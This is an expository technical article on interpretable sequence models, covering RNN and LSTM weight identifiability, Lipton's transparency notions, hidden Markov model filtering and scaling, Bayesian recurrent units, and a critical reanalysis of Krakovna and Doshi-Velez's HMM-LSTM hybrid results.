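# Sequence models built to be readable: probabilistic structure, sparsity and the limits of following them by hand

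## Two ways to understand a sequence model: reading its weights and following its steps

A sequence model takes in an ordered series of items, such as the characters of a text or a patient's hourly measurements, and at each point gives probabilities for the next item or for a label for that point. Speech recognition, translation and medical monitoring all use such models. The most accurate ones are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights little by little to improve the predictions, but no one decides what a particular weight should mean, which makes the networks hard to interpret. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez (2016), in *Increasing the Interpretability of Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hidden Markov Models*, attribute the slow uptake of recurrent networks in health care to practitioners' reluctance to let an opaque system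 make crucial decisions.

A person can understand a sequence model in at least two ways. They may know what each weight stands for, or they may be able to do the arithmetic step by step from an input to the prediction. Researchers have built several families of networks to allow one or the other, some by making every weight a parameter of a stated probabilistic model and others by forcing most of the weights to zero.

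### The recurrent update

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one element at a time and carries along a vector, the hidden state, that holds whatever it has retained so far. Write x_t for the input at step t and h_t for the hidden state after that step. The plain recurrent update is

h_t = σ(W h_(t−1) + V x_t + b)

The matrix W multiplies the old state, V multiplies the new input, and b is a vector of constants. The function σ acts on each entry separately; a common choice is tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1. The matrix U turns the hidden state into a prediction. Each entry of the hidden state is one unit of the network, and the entry of W in row i and column j sets how strongly unit j at the previous step affects unit i at the current one.

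So far nothing is hidden. The trouble shows up in a network of two units. Leave out σ for the moment, and let unit 1 count quotation marks and lose a tenth of its count at every step, while unit 2 counts brackets and loses half. Then

```
W = | 0.9   0  |
    |  0   0.5 |
```

Anyone can read this matrix: there are two separate memories, one slow and one fast. Swapping the units, along with their weights, puts 0.5 first and 0.9 second and changes no output. That does little harm. But suppose the network stores the sum and the difference of the two counts instead of the counts themselves. With V and U adjusted to match, every output is again exactly the same, and the recurrent matrix is now

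```
W' = | 0.7  0.2 |
     | 0.2  0.7 |
```

Neither memory is visible in W' any more. A reader would think W' describes two similar units that feed into each other and fade at a rate of 0.7, a rate that does not appear in the original description.

With tanh back in place, exact mixing of this kind is mostly impossible. In *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks*, Albertini and Sontag proved that for recurrent networks of nearly this form, outside a small exceptional set, the input-output behaviour determines the weights up to reordering the units and flipping the sign of everything that enters and leaves a unit. (Without σ, any change of basis preserves the behaviour.) A network with n units therefore has 2^n · n! equivalent versions, which is 8 for two units and about 10^188 for a hundred. These versions differ only in how the units are labelled, which a patient reader could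 handle.

The more serious difficulty is that different weights can produce approximately the same behavior. For small signals tanh is almost a straight line, so mixing units barely changes what the network computes, and a network only has to behave well on the inputs it meets. Dräger (2026), in *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space*, removed selected couplings from the recurrent matrices of trained tanh networks and left the input and output maps unchanged. On a copying task, some of the networks lost little accuracy after some removals, but other couplings were necessary. Which couplings mattered varied across tasks and trained networks, so the size of a change to W is a poor guide to its effect. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) reports that as tasks get harder, the dynamics of trained networks can become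 more alike while their weights become less alike.

Training also does not reward a network for giving each unit one meaning. Some units have one anyway. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, found memory cells that track line length, quotation marks and brackets. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez estimated that around 10% of the memory dimensions in that work were readable. They trained their own ten-unit network on the source code of the Linux kernel and found that most of its dimensions tracked comment characters. They concluded that the network probably had a distributed representation, with one feature spread over many units. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, name superposition as a suspected reason that units lack a single meaning. On this hypothesis, an ordinary network approximates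 a much larger and tidier sparse network, which it has to pack into too few units.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) estimated how often single weights can be read in transformers, which draw on all the preceding text directly instead of carrying a hidden state from step to step. They deleted one weight at a time, had a language model describe where in a text the deletion changed the prediction, and checked the description on fresh text. In two ordinary transformers, 1.5% and 0.4% of the sampled weights passed this check. In two transformers trained to have mostly zero weights, about 10% and 15% of the non-zero weights passed. The models were small, and the test shows only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

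### Gates

Many of the networks in this field are not plain RNNs but long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. An LSTM adds a second vector, the cell state c_t, as its long-term store, and controls it with gates. A gate is a number between 0 and 1, computed afresh at every step for every cell. The input gate i sets how much new content enters the cell, the forget gate f how much old content stays, and the output gate o how much of the cell the rest of the network sees. In the form now standard,

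```
i_t = sigm(W_i h_(t−1) + V_i x_t + b_i)
f_t = sigm(W_f h_(t−1) + V_f x_t + b_f)
o_t = sigm(W_o h_(t−1) + V_o x_t + b_o)
g_t = tanh(W_g h_(t−1) + V_g x_t + b_g)

c_t = f_t · c_(t−1) + i_t · g_t
h_t = o_t · tanh(c_t)
```

where sigm(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and the dot multiplies entry by entry. The vector g_t is the candidate for new content. A cell whose forget gate stands at 1 and whose input gate stands at 0 keeps its value unchanged for as long as that lasts, which is how an LSTM can carry an opening bracket across a long line of code.

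Gates make the weights harder to read. There are four recurrent matrices instead of one, and because the gates multiply, the effect of one weight at any moment depends on the others. For example, an entry of W_g has no effect on the cell it feeds while that cell's input gate is shut. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler design with two gates and no separate cell state, has the same property.

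### Priors, posteriors and two kinds of zero

Models with readable weights often start from probability theory. The prior is the probability given to something before the data are seen, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. Suppose 10% of the characters in a program lie inside comments, so the prior probability of being inside a comment is 0.1. The next character is an asterisk, which makes up 20% of characters inside comments and 1% of those outside. Multiplying gives 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 for "inside" and 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for "outside", so the posterior probability of being inside a comment is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.009), or about 69%.

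A prior can also favour solutions of a particular form. The Laplace prior gives a number h a probability density proportional to exp(−ν|h|), which has a sharp peak at zero. Finding the most probable hidden vector under this prior and Gaussian noise means minimising the squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries. In the solution, many entries are typically exactly zero. A vector or matrix whose entries are mostly zero is called sparse.

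Weight sparsity means that most weights are zero whatever the input, so a reader has fewer connections to look up. Activation sparsity means that most units are zero on a given input, so there are fewer units to follow for that input, though a different few may be active on the next. The Laplace prior above yields activation sparsity, and the weights around the hidden vector can all be non-zero. The sparsest transformers of Gao and colleagues have both kinds, with about 1 weight in 1,000 and 1 activation in 4 non-zero. A mixture-of-experts model, which sends each input through only a few of its many sub-networks, counts as weight-dense because nearly all its weights are non-zero.

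### Lipton's three notions

In 2016 the word "interpretable" was widely used but had no agreed meaning. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) used "transparency" for the part of interpretability that concerns how a model works, and divided it into three notions.

Simulatability applies to the whole model. A person should be able to take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation that leads to the prediction in reasonable time. Lipton acknowledged that "reasonable" is subjective, but human capacity is limited enough that interpretations can differ by only several orders of magnitude. He also noted that a large model can need little work per prediction. A balanced decision tree with 1,024 leaves, for example, reaches any prediction after ten yes-or-no tests. Simulatability can therefore require that the whole model be small, or only that each prediction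 take few steps.

Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation, which rules out models with obscure inputs. But a weight that is easy to explain can still mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or weak immunity. The weight is easy to describe in either case, but a reader who took it as a fact about vaccines would be wrong in at least one of them.

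Algorithmic transparency applies to the training procedure. One can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution, but nobody could give such a guarantee in advance for deep networks.

A model's family doesn't determine whether it has any of these properties. A linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts its candidate models by Lipton's scheme. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) instead nests the properties, so that a simulatable model must also be decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Lipton's looser scheme is more useful here because nesting rules out by definition the cases that matter most for sequence models, where one property is present without the other.

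Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) explain in *Beyond Sparsity* that simulatability in particular is useful because a clinician who can work through a prediction can see what changes when an input is altered slightly, and can check the intermediate steps against medical knowledge. They judge that even a simple network of a few dozen units has far too many connections to work through this way, and that networks for sequences are harder still.

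### Model interpretability and human interpretability

In *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks Using Sequential Sparse Recovery*, published the same year as Lipton's paper, Wisdom, Powers and colleagues (2016) derived the structure of a recurrent network from a sparse probabilistic model. They distinguished their goal from that of earlier work on LSTMs, describing it as "not human interpretability, but model interpretability", by which they meant that every component of the network had a basis in an explicit probabilistic model. They hoped that such a network would be a better starting point for models that humans could interpret, but did not claim to have built such a model.

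Here, a network has model-level interpretability when someone has written down a probabilistic model and a rule that matches every weight to a parameter of that model or to a fixed formula in its parameters. The match must still hold after training. For example, a weight that stands for a variance loses its meaning if training makes it negative. This definition is close to decomposability, but it doesn't require the named quantity to be intuitive. Wisdom and colleagues call their weights "perfectly interpretable" as parameters of a statistical model, which is true for a statistician but may not help a nurse. Simulatability, as Lipton defined it, is the strictest of the many versions of interpretability in the human sense and the easiest to test, and it does not concern what the weights mean.

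A model can have readable weights but take too many steps to follow by hand. In a hidden Markov model (HMM), an unseen state changes according to a table of transition probabilities and emits each observation according to a second table. If the model has 200 states, every entry still has a clear meaning, such as the probability that state 37 follows state 12, but carrying the state probabilities forward by one character takes 200 × 200 = 40,000 multiplications. A person doing one every ten seconds, without sleep, would need more than four and a half days. An LSTM with 100 units needs the same number for its four recurrent matrices (4 × 100 × 100), so the HMM's readable weights don't reduce the work.

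The reverse case fits in two lines. Let x_t be 1 when the current character is a quotation mark and 0 otherwise, start both units at 0, and update them by

```
u_t = 1 if u_(t−1) − v_(t−1) + x_t > 0.5, otherwise 0
v_t = 1 if u_(t−1) − v_(t−1) + x_t > 1.5, otherwise 0
```

with u_t − v_t as the output. This is a recurrent network with a step function for σ and recurrent weights of 1 and −1. A child could run it with a pencil. The output is 1 after the first quotation mark, stays at 1 until the second, and then returns to 0, so it signals whether the text is inside a quotation. Yet no weight here is a probability, a variance or any other parameter of a stated probabilistic model, and neither unit on its own means "inside a quotation"; only their difference does. Someone who traces a few inputs will work out what the network is for. That understanding comes from following the steps, and the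 weights alone would hardly have supplied it.

### Explanation by design and after the fact

The models discussed so far are interpretable by design, meaning that their structure is meant to be understood. Post-hoc explanation instead takes a trained model as it stands and adds an account of it, such as a description in words, a map of which inputs most affected the output, or a list of similar past cases. As Lipton notes, its great advantage is that it gives up no predictive performance. But the account may be plausible and wrong, especially if someone has tuned it to please its audience. Such accounts are also often local, so moving one pixel of an image may considerably change the map of important pixels. In *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) distinguish explanation from simulation: a list of important features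 may explain a prediction, but nobody can reproduce the prediction from the list without the procedure that turns features into output. Interpretability by design has drawbacks too. Gao and colleagues describe their weight-sparse networks as extremely inefficient to train and run. The two approaches can also be combined, as in the weight-by-weight test of Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, a post-hoc method that works best on networks designed to be sparse.

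### How to measure prediction

To judge that price one needs a measure of how well a sequence model predicts. The basic one is log-likelihood per character. At each position the model gives a probability to every possible next character; take the logarithm of the probability it gave to the character that actually came, and average over the text:

LL = (1/T) Σ ln p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1))

The score, LL, is at most zero, and values closer to zero are better. Cross-entropy loss, the usual training objective, is the same number with the sign reversed. Bits per character is −LL/ln 2, the average number of binary digits an ideal compression scheme based on the model's probabilities would need per character. Perplexity is e^(−LL), the number of equally likely options that would give the same uncertainty.

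Krakovna and Doshi-Velez's scores for the Linux source code show how the three relate. Their logarithms very probably use base e, because their training rule, which also appears in the June 2016 version of the paper, raises e to the power of the negative score.

| Model | Log-likelihood per character | Bits per character | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMM, 10 states | −2.76 | 3.98 | 15.8 |
| LSTM, 10 units | −2.17 | 3.13 | 8.8 |
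| LSTM, 20 units | −1.88 | 2.71 | 6.6 |

The HMM assigns the correct character a geometric mean probability of about 6%, and the larger LSTM about 15%. A gain of 0.03 in log-likelihood raises this probability by a relative 3% or so, for example from 15% to 15.5%.

Scores are comparable only on the same data with the same unit of prediction. A perplexity of 80 per word is better than one of 6.6 per character if words average six characters, counting the space, because it then equals about 2.1 per character. The number of possible outcomes also matters. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez also report −0.68 for an HMM that predicts heartbeats from one patient's signals. That is only slightly better than chance, even though it is much higher than −2.76. There are two possible outcomes at each moment, a beat or no beat, and giving each equal probability would score −0.69.

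## Hidden Markov models, alone and joined to an LSTM

The hidden Markov model that scored −2.76 on the Linux source code predicts much worse than a ten-unit LSTM, but every number in it is a probability that a person can explain in a sentence. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez joined an HMM to a small LSTM to try to get both readability and better predictions. Their gain depends on how an HMM computes and how much a reader can learn from its tables.

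### The filtering update

An HMM has n hidden states and an alphabet of m symbols. Its transition table A gives the probability A_ij that state j follows state i, and its emission table gives the probability O_j(x) that state j produces the symbol x. Adding n probabilities for the starting state brings the total to n² + nm + n numbers, the same count as in *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025). The model assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and that each symbol depends only on the state that produces it.

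Nobody observes the states, so a prediction has to work with a belief b_t, the vector of posterior probabilities of the states given all symbols up to step t. Filtering means updating this belief when a new symbol arrives:

```
predict:     p_t(j) = Σ_i b_(t−1)(i) · A_ij
multiply:    q_t(j) = p_t(j) · O_j(x_t)
normalise:   b_t(j) = q_t(j) / Σ_k q_t(k)
```

The first line adds up the probabilities of all the ways of arriving in state j. It uses only the old belief, because earlier symbols have no further influence once the old state is known. The other two lines apply Bayes's theorem, with p_t as the prior and b_t as the posterior.

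Suppose the belief is (0.5, 0.5), the transition rows are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8), and the next symbol has probability 0.7 in state 1 and 0.1 in state 2. The predicted probability of state 1 is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, which leaves 0.45 for state 2. Multiplying by the emission probabilities gives 0.385 and 0.045, which add up to 0.43. Dividing by 0.43 gives a new belief of about (0.895, 0.105). The sum, 0.43, is the model's predicted probability for this symbol, so the symbol contributes ln 0.43, or about −0.84, to the log-likelihood.

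This is a recurrent network. Write x_t as a vector with a 1 for the current symbol and 0 elsewhere, and let softmax stand for the function that exponentiates every entry of a vector and divides by the total. The three lines then become

b_t = softmax( ln(W b_(t−1)) + V x_t )

where W is the transition table with rows and columns exchanged, and V holds the logarithms of the emission probabilities. Compared with the plain recurrent update, the constants have gone and there is an extra logarithm. The hidden state is the belief. Garner and Tong (2019), in *A Bayesian Approach to Recurrence in Neural Networks*, credit Bridle with showing earlier that a suitably designed network can carry out this recursion. In some cases an ordinary network can do it too: *On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs* (2024) contains a proof that if the transitions are deterministic, a one-layer RNN reproduces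 the belief without error. Its hidden vector needs a length proportional to nm, and its σ sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone.

One can also fold the two tables into a single matrix for each symbol, with entries A_ij · O_j(x). For the symbol in the example it is

```
T = | 0.63  0.01 |
    | 0.14  0.08 |
```

and multiplying (0.5, 0.5) by it gives (0.385, 0.045) at once. A whole text becomes a product of such matrices, and the normalising can wait until the end. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses HMMs with one matrix per symbol as simple models of natural text. They suit experiments on what a language model has inferred, because the correct belief is known at every step.

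*Scaling Hidden Markov Language Models* (Chiu and Rush, 2020) describes two further differences between HMMs and ordinary RNNs. An HMM's matrix products can be grouped in any way, so a computer can process distant parts of a text in parallel. An HMM also keeps the movement of the hidden state separate from the symbols, so one can calculate exactly how probable each state was at any point, given the whole text. An RNN mixes the two, which often makes it more accurate but rules out that calculation.

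### What the tables leave unclear

The entry A_12 is the probability that state 2 follows state 1, but the tables do not show what either state represents. The states' numbers are arbitrary, and renumbering them changes nothing, just as with the units of an RNN. A person has to name the states after training by looking at what each one emits. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez did this by colouring text according to the state of a ten-state HMM. On Shakespeare, one state corresponded to spaces, another to punctuation and the ends of words, and another to some of the vowels. They described only a few of the ten states, and "some of the vowels" is too vague to serve as a name. So an HMM that is interpretable by design still needs some post-hoc explanation.

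Like renumbering, duplicating a state can change an HMM's parameters without changing its predictions. Suppose we replace state 2 in the two-state example with two copies, 2a and 2b, that have the same emission probabilities and the same outgoing transition probabilities. We can then split the 0.1 probability of moving from state 1 to state 2 into 0.05 and 0.05, or into 0.09 and 0.01, and every prediction stays the same. An HMM with more states than its data require can therefore contain transition probabilities that no amount of text would determine.

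Training adds a practical problem, because the final model depends on the starting values. *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2025) trained HMMs with a compressed transition table, starting either from random numbers or from a combination of smaller, already trained HMMs. With 4,096 states, the random start reached 2.25 bits per character on held-out text and the start from smaller HMMs reached 2.14. With 32,768 states, they reached 1.88 and 1.81. The random start had either settled on a worse solution or not finished improving. Either way, a reader who interprets the final table is interpreting one of many that training could have produced.

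The most serious limitation of an HMM is its memory. Its only record of the past is which of its n states it is in, which holds at most log₂ n bits, or about 3.3 bits for ten states. Tracking independently whether the text is inside a comment, a quotation and a bracket takes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states, and each further yes-or-no fact doubles the number. An LSTM can in principle store each fact in its own cell. Researchers have given HMMs more memory by adding a great many states or by running many small HMMs side by side.

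### HMMs with up to half a million states

Filtering with a full transition table takes about n² multiplications per symbol for n states, which long kept HMM language models small. In 2020, Chiu and Rush reached 32,768 states by dividing them into 128 groups of 256 and allowing each word to come from only one group. Once the word is known, only 256 states remain possible, so each update uses a 256 × 256 block of the transition table. During training, they switched off a random half of the states in each group for every batch of text, which kept the model from relying on a few states.

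They tested the model on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English newspaper text, and on WikiText-2, taken from Wikipedia. The scores are perplexities per word, so lower is better.

| Model | Penn Treebank, validation | Penn Treebank, test | WikiText-2, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of five-word sequences | not given | 141.2 | 234.3 |
| HMM, 900 states | 284.6 | not given | not given |
| HMM, 32,768 states | 125.0 | 116.0 | 158.2 |
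| LSTM, two layers of 256 units | 93.6 | 88.8 | 117.5 |
| AWD-LSTM (a larger, carefully regularised LSTM) | 60.0 | 57.3 | 65.8 |

The large HMM performed far better than the earlier one with 900 states, but worse than an LSTM that needs a comparable amount of computation. Performance kept improving with more states, up to 2^16, but each increase brought a smaller gain.

Chiu and Rush gave each state and each word a vector of 256 numbers and used a small neural network to turn these vectors into the transition and emission tables. In a version with 2^14 states, this took 7.2 million parameters, against 423 million for tables stored directly, and improved validation perplexity from 169 to 134. The resulting tables can be read as probabilities, like those of any other HMM. But the trained parameters lack model-level interpretability, because an entry in a state's vector has no more stated meaning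 than a weight in an LSTM.

*Low-Rank Constraints for Fast Inference in Structured Models* (Chiu, Deng and Rush, 2022) saves time in another way, by restricting the rank of the transition table. Each state in effect leads first to one of r intermediate classes, and the class then leads to the next state, which takes little computation if r is small. *Dynamic Programming in Rank Space* (2022) reports a perplexity 4.8 points lower on the Penn Treebank with the same 2^14 states. It also points out that states and classes alternate along the sequence, so the classes can equally well be treated as the states. The number of hidden states therefore depends partly on how the model is described. For example, a model with 32,768 states and rank 2,048 is roughly equivalent to one with 2,048 states and rank 32,768.

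In 2025, Zhang and colleagues scaled an HMM to 2^19 = 524,288 states. They start from two small HMMs, whose combined state is a pair of numbers. Each transition updates one number and then the other, and training then lets each update depend on both numbers. With n combined states, this takes about 2n^(3/2) operations per symbol instead of n². On text8, a body of Wikipedia text reduced to 26 letters and the space, the model scored 1.57 bits per character, an improvement on 1.69 for the largest ordinary HMM they could run. On the One Billion Word data, split into pieces of words, perplexity fell from 320.78 to 190.34. Two diffusion models, which generate text by gradually removing noise, had perplexities of at most 137.9 and 40.24 on the same data.

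Zhang and colleagues also found that they could drop up to 90% of the hidden states during a forward pass without a significant loss. In the largest model, that would still leave about 52,000 states, too many for anyone to name. So the HMMs that predict best lack much of what made the ten-state model attractive to a reader.

### Gates derived from Bayes's theorem

The alternative is to run many two-state HMMs side by side, each tracking whether one feature is present. H such units can represent 2^H combinations of features, but the number of transition probabilities grows only in proportion to H. *Bayesian Recurrent Units and the Forward-Backward Algorithm* (Bittar and Garner, 2022) builds a recurrent layer this way, and the layer's sigmoid activation function follows from the model.

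Let α_t be the probability that the feature is present after step t, and p_t the probability just before the new input. Bayes's theorem takes a simple form in terms of log odds, written logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)): the posterior log odds equal the prior log odds plus the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Now assume that the input follows a Gaussian distribution whether or not the feature is present, with different means μ₁ and μ₂ but the same covariance Σ. The quadratic terms cancel in the ratio, and its logarithm becomes w·x_t + b, where w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂). Hence

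```
p_t = τ₁₁ α_(t−1) + τ₀₁ (1 − α_(t−1))
α_t = sigm( w·x_t + b + logit(p_t) )
```

Here τ₁₁ is the probability that a present feature stays and τ₀₁ is the probability that an absent one appears. The recurrence comes entirely from the change in the prior p_t over time. If p_t were fixed, its logit would be another constant and the unit would be an ordinary one without recurrence. The earlier example fits these equations. With τ₁₁ = 0.9, τ₀₁ = 0.2 and a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.1 = 7, the log odds are 0.20 + 1.95 = 2.15, and sigm(2.15) is again about 0.895.

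Garner and Tong had earlier derived a forget gate by similar means. They introduce a second unseen variable, which records whether the context is still relevant, and write z for its probability. For example, a feature of a sentence loses its relevance when the sentence ends. If the context still applies, the feature stays as it was, and if not, it returns to its general frequency p. The prior for the next step is therefore

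(1 − z) p + z h

where h is the unit's previous output. With h = 0.9, p = 0.1 and z = 0.8, the prior is 0.74; when z drops to 0 at the end of the sentence, it falls back to 0.1. Here z takes the place of an LSTM's forget gate, and it has a stated meaning. The unit is still a two-state HMM, with transition probabilities that change from step to step: τ₁₁ = z + (1 − z)p and τ₀₁ = (1 − z)p.

In practice this exact version gave Garner and Tong trouble. The logit runs off to infinity as a probability approaches 0 or 1, which made training unstable, and the derivation gave no reason for units to influence one another, as they do in an LSTM. So they let each feature depend on a weighted average of all the previous features and replaced the logit by a straight line. The result is

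h_t = sigm( W x_t + b + z_(t−1) · (R h_(t−1) + c) )

which closely resembles part of a GRU, and becomes the plain recurrent layer if z is always 1. But the entries of R began as the shares of a weighted average, which have a limited total, and after the straight-line approximation Garner and Tong no longer limit them. A trained entry of 6.3, say, is not a share of anything. The derivation explains why a gated network has its form, but it does not give the trained weights the meanings they had at the start.

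Bittar and Garner kept the exact meanings by giving up the gate and the influence between units. They tested the units on recognising phonemes in TIMIT, a collection of recorded English speech. Two layers of these Bayesian units alone had an error rate of 23.6%. A calculation that follows from the same parameters and also takes later sound into account lowered this to 22.7%. Four layers of light GRUs, a simplified gated network, had an error rate of 14.83%. Adding one layer of the Bayesian units on top reduced it to 13.96%. Adding a fifth GRU layer instead gave about the same rate (13.99%), but that layer had seven times as many parameters as the Bayesian one.

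The independent units thus work well on features that a larger network has already separated. A person can read how persistent each feature is, but the feature's content depends on four layers of ordinary gated units beneath it. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez's hybrids, which place a hidden Markov model and an LSTM side by side, raise the same problem.

### Three combinations of an HMM and an LSTM

Krakovna and Doshi-Velez modelled three texts character by character: about a million characters of Shakespeare, and five million each of Linux source code and the Penn Treebank. Krakovna's doctoral dissertation, *Building Interpretable Models* (2016), gives the fullest results. For the HMMs trained on text, they used 10 or 20 states and fitted the models by sampling. The sampling procedure starts by giving every character a random state. Each round then draws a new sequence of states given the current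 tables, counts how often each state followed each other state and produced each character, and draws new tables that fit those counts.

One combination fits an HMM to the hidden vectors that a trained LSTM produces at each character, without changing the LSTM. The HMM has 20 states, each with a Gaussian distribution over these vectors, and was meant to show broadly how the LSTM moves from one kind of situation to another. This HMM predicted text worse than HMMs trained directly on the characters, even one with only 10 states. On Shakespeare it scored −2.74, compared with −2.50 for the 20-state character HMM and −2.69 for the 10-state one. On the Penn Treebank it scored −2.58, compared with −2.28 for the 20-state character HMM and −2.43 for the 10-state one.

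Krakovna observed that the prediction score fell as training went on, and thought the HMM was probably fitting the vectors at the expense of predicting the next character. That is plausible, since the fit does not reward prediction, and the size of a change in the hidden vector may not reflect its effect on the output. The choice of 20 states is also questionable. It came from an analysis in which 20 directions captured almost all the variation in the vectors, but the number of directions does not determine the number of clusters. If the vectors could take two positions along each direction independently, there would be about a million clusters.

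The sequential hybrid starts from the text instead. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez first train an HMM on the characters and then freeze it. At every step its belief goes to the output layer alongside the LSTM's hidden vector, so that the probabilities of the next character are

softmax( U h_t + B b_t )

with one column of B for each HMM state. The LSTM trains with the belief already available, and only has to fill in what the HMM misses. The HMM and the LSTM each read the text separately and meet only in this sum, which is a real advantage for a reader. For any prediction one can calculate how much of a character's score comes from the belief and how much from the LSTM. An entry of B is the amount that full confidence in one state would add to the score of one character.

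The joint hybrid has the same form, but gradient descent trains the HMM and the LSTM together, about ten times more slowly. An HMM trained alone is fitted to describe the text as closely as possible. Under joint training, its tables can describe the text less well if that improves the combined prediction, and its emission probabilities then no longer have to match how often characters occur. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez give no score for a jointly trained HMM without its LSTM, so the size of this effect is unknown.

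### Scores at equal size

Krakovna and Doshi-Velez emphasise that the hybrids usually beat an LSTM with the same number of units. That comparison favours the hybrids, which have additional parameters. On Shakespeare, a plain ten-unit LSTM with 2,130 parameters scores −2.23. A sequential hybrid with 5 LSTM units, 20 HMM states and a printed count of 2,165 parameters scores −2.26, slightly worse. The joint hybrid with 5 units and 10 states scores −2.21 with a printed count of only 1,515. (These are all validation scores, on text held out from training. The training scores stand in the next column of the dissertation's tables and are mostly a little better.)

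But the printed counts omit the HMM's own tables. For each HMM state, Krakovna's formula adds only one output weight per character, which accounts for B. The Shakespeare text has 65 different characters, so a ten-state HMM contains 650 emission probabilities and 100 transition probabilities. With these included, the joint hybrid has 2,265 parameters instead of 1,515, and the sequential one with 20 states has 3,865 instead of 2,165. The following table gives validation scores with the full counts in brackets, leaving out only the few probabilities for the starting state.

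| Model | Shakespeare | Linux | Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMM, 10 states | −2.69 (750) | −2.76 (1,100) | −2.43 (600) |
| HMM, 20 states | −2.50 (1,700) | −2.55 (2,400) | −2.28 (1,400) |
| LSTM, 5 units | −2.41 (865) | −2.54 (1,215) | −2.22 (715) |
| Sequential, 5 units and 10 states | −2.30 (2,265) | −2.33 (3,315) | −2.14 (1,815) |
| Joint, 5 units and 10 states | −2.21 (2,265) | −2.35 (3,315) | −2.08 (1,815) |
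| LSTM, 10 units | −2.23 (2,130) | −2.17 (2,830) | −1.99 (1,830) |
| Sequential, 5 units and 20 states | −2.26 (3,865) | −2.25 (5,615) | −2.06 (3,115) |
| LSTM, 15 units | −2.10 (3,795) | −2.03 (4,845) | −1.82 (3,345) |

On the Penn Treebank, the small hybrids and the ten-unit LSTM are almost the same size, with 1,815 and 1,830 parameters, and the LSTM gives the correct character about 9% more probability than the joint hybrid and 16% more than the sequential one. On Linux, the LSTM does better than the hybrids with fewer parameters. A hybrid does as well as the LSTM only on Shakespeare, where the joint model's lead of 0.02 means it gives the correct character 2% more probability.

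Such a small lead is weak evidence, since the results tables give one score per model and no spread over repeated training runs. The joint hybrid's results also changed a great deal during 2016. In the June version of the paper, Krakovna and Doshi-Velez reported −3.02 on Shakespeare for 10 units and 10 states, worse than any plain HMM, and concluded that joint training did worse than an LSTM of the same size. Later versions give −2.12 for that model. The dissertation concludes that hybrids and LSTMs with equal parameter counts perform similarly, but this overrates the sequential hybrid if the parameter count includes the HMM's tables.

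Krakovna adds that a hybrid's extra parameters are arguably easier to interpret than the matrices inside an LSTM. This is the better argument for the design, because someone might accept a somewhat worse score to be able to read a large part of the model, provided that part does much of the predicting.

### What the HMM explains as the LSTM grows

The next table gives the change in validation score when a ten-state HMM is added to an LSTM of a given size. Positive numbers mean the HMM helped.

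| LSTM units | Shakespeare, sequential | Shakespeare, joint | Linux, sequential | Linux, joint | Penn Treebank, sequential | Penn Treebank, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.11 | +0.20 | +0.21 | +0.19 | +0.08 | +0.14 |
| 10 | +0.04 | +0.11 | +0.03 | −0.01 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| 15 | −0.03 | +0.07 | +0.07 | +0.03 | +0.01 | not given |
| 20 | −0.02 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

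(For the joint hybrids with 10 and 20 units, the printed parameter counts fit an HMM with 20 states, so either those counts or the stated number of states is wrong.)

Adding the HMM to a 20-unit LSTM makes almost no difference, except in the joint model on Shakespeare. On that text, the sequential hybrid is slightly worse than the plain LSTM at 15 and 20 units, although Krakovna and Doshi-Velez write that it does a bit better on all the texts. An LSTM of this size has evidently learned most of what a ten-state HMM captures, but it is tiny compared with the networks that people wanted to understand in 2016, which had hundreds of units.

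On Linux, the HMM alone scores −2.76 and the sequential hybrid with 20 units scores −1.87, so the hybrid gives the correct character about 2.4 times as much probability. To understand that improvement, a reader has to look inside the LSTM.

The hybrid may still use its HMM even if its gain in score is small, because the output layer may rely on the belief for things that the LSTM would otherwise have learned. The coloured passages, in which the LSTM's vectors are sorted into ten clusters, suggest that the two parts learned somewhat different features. On inspection of the Shakespeare hybrid with 10 units and 10 states, both parts recognised spaces, but only the HMM picked up vowels, and the LSTM identified punctuation incompletely. A more direct test, which Krakovna and Doshi-Velez do not report, would set B to zero in the trained hybrid and measure how much worse its predictions become.

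Krakovna also tested whether the LSTM would become simpler if the HMM handled the simple features. For each LSTM unit, she trained a decision tree to predict the unit's value from the ten preceding characters, and used the size of the tree as a measure of complexity. On Shakespeare, the average size was 19.2 for a plain ten-unit LSTM and 17.8 for the hybrid with ten states. On Linux it was 17.2 and 18.8, and on the Penn Treebank 20.6 and 20.8. These differences are small compared with the variation between units, so the LSTM was no easier to read even though the HMM had taken over part of the work.

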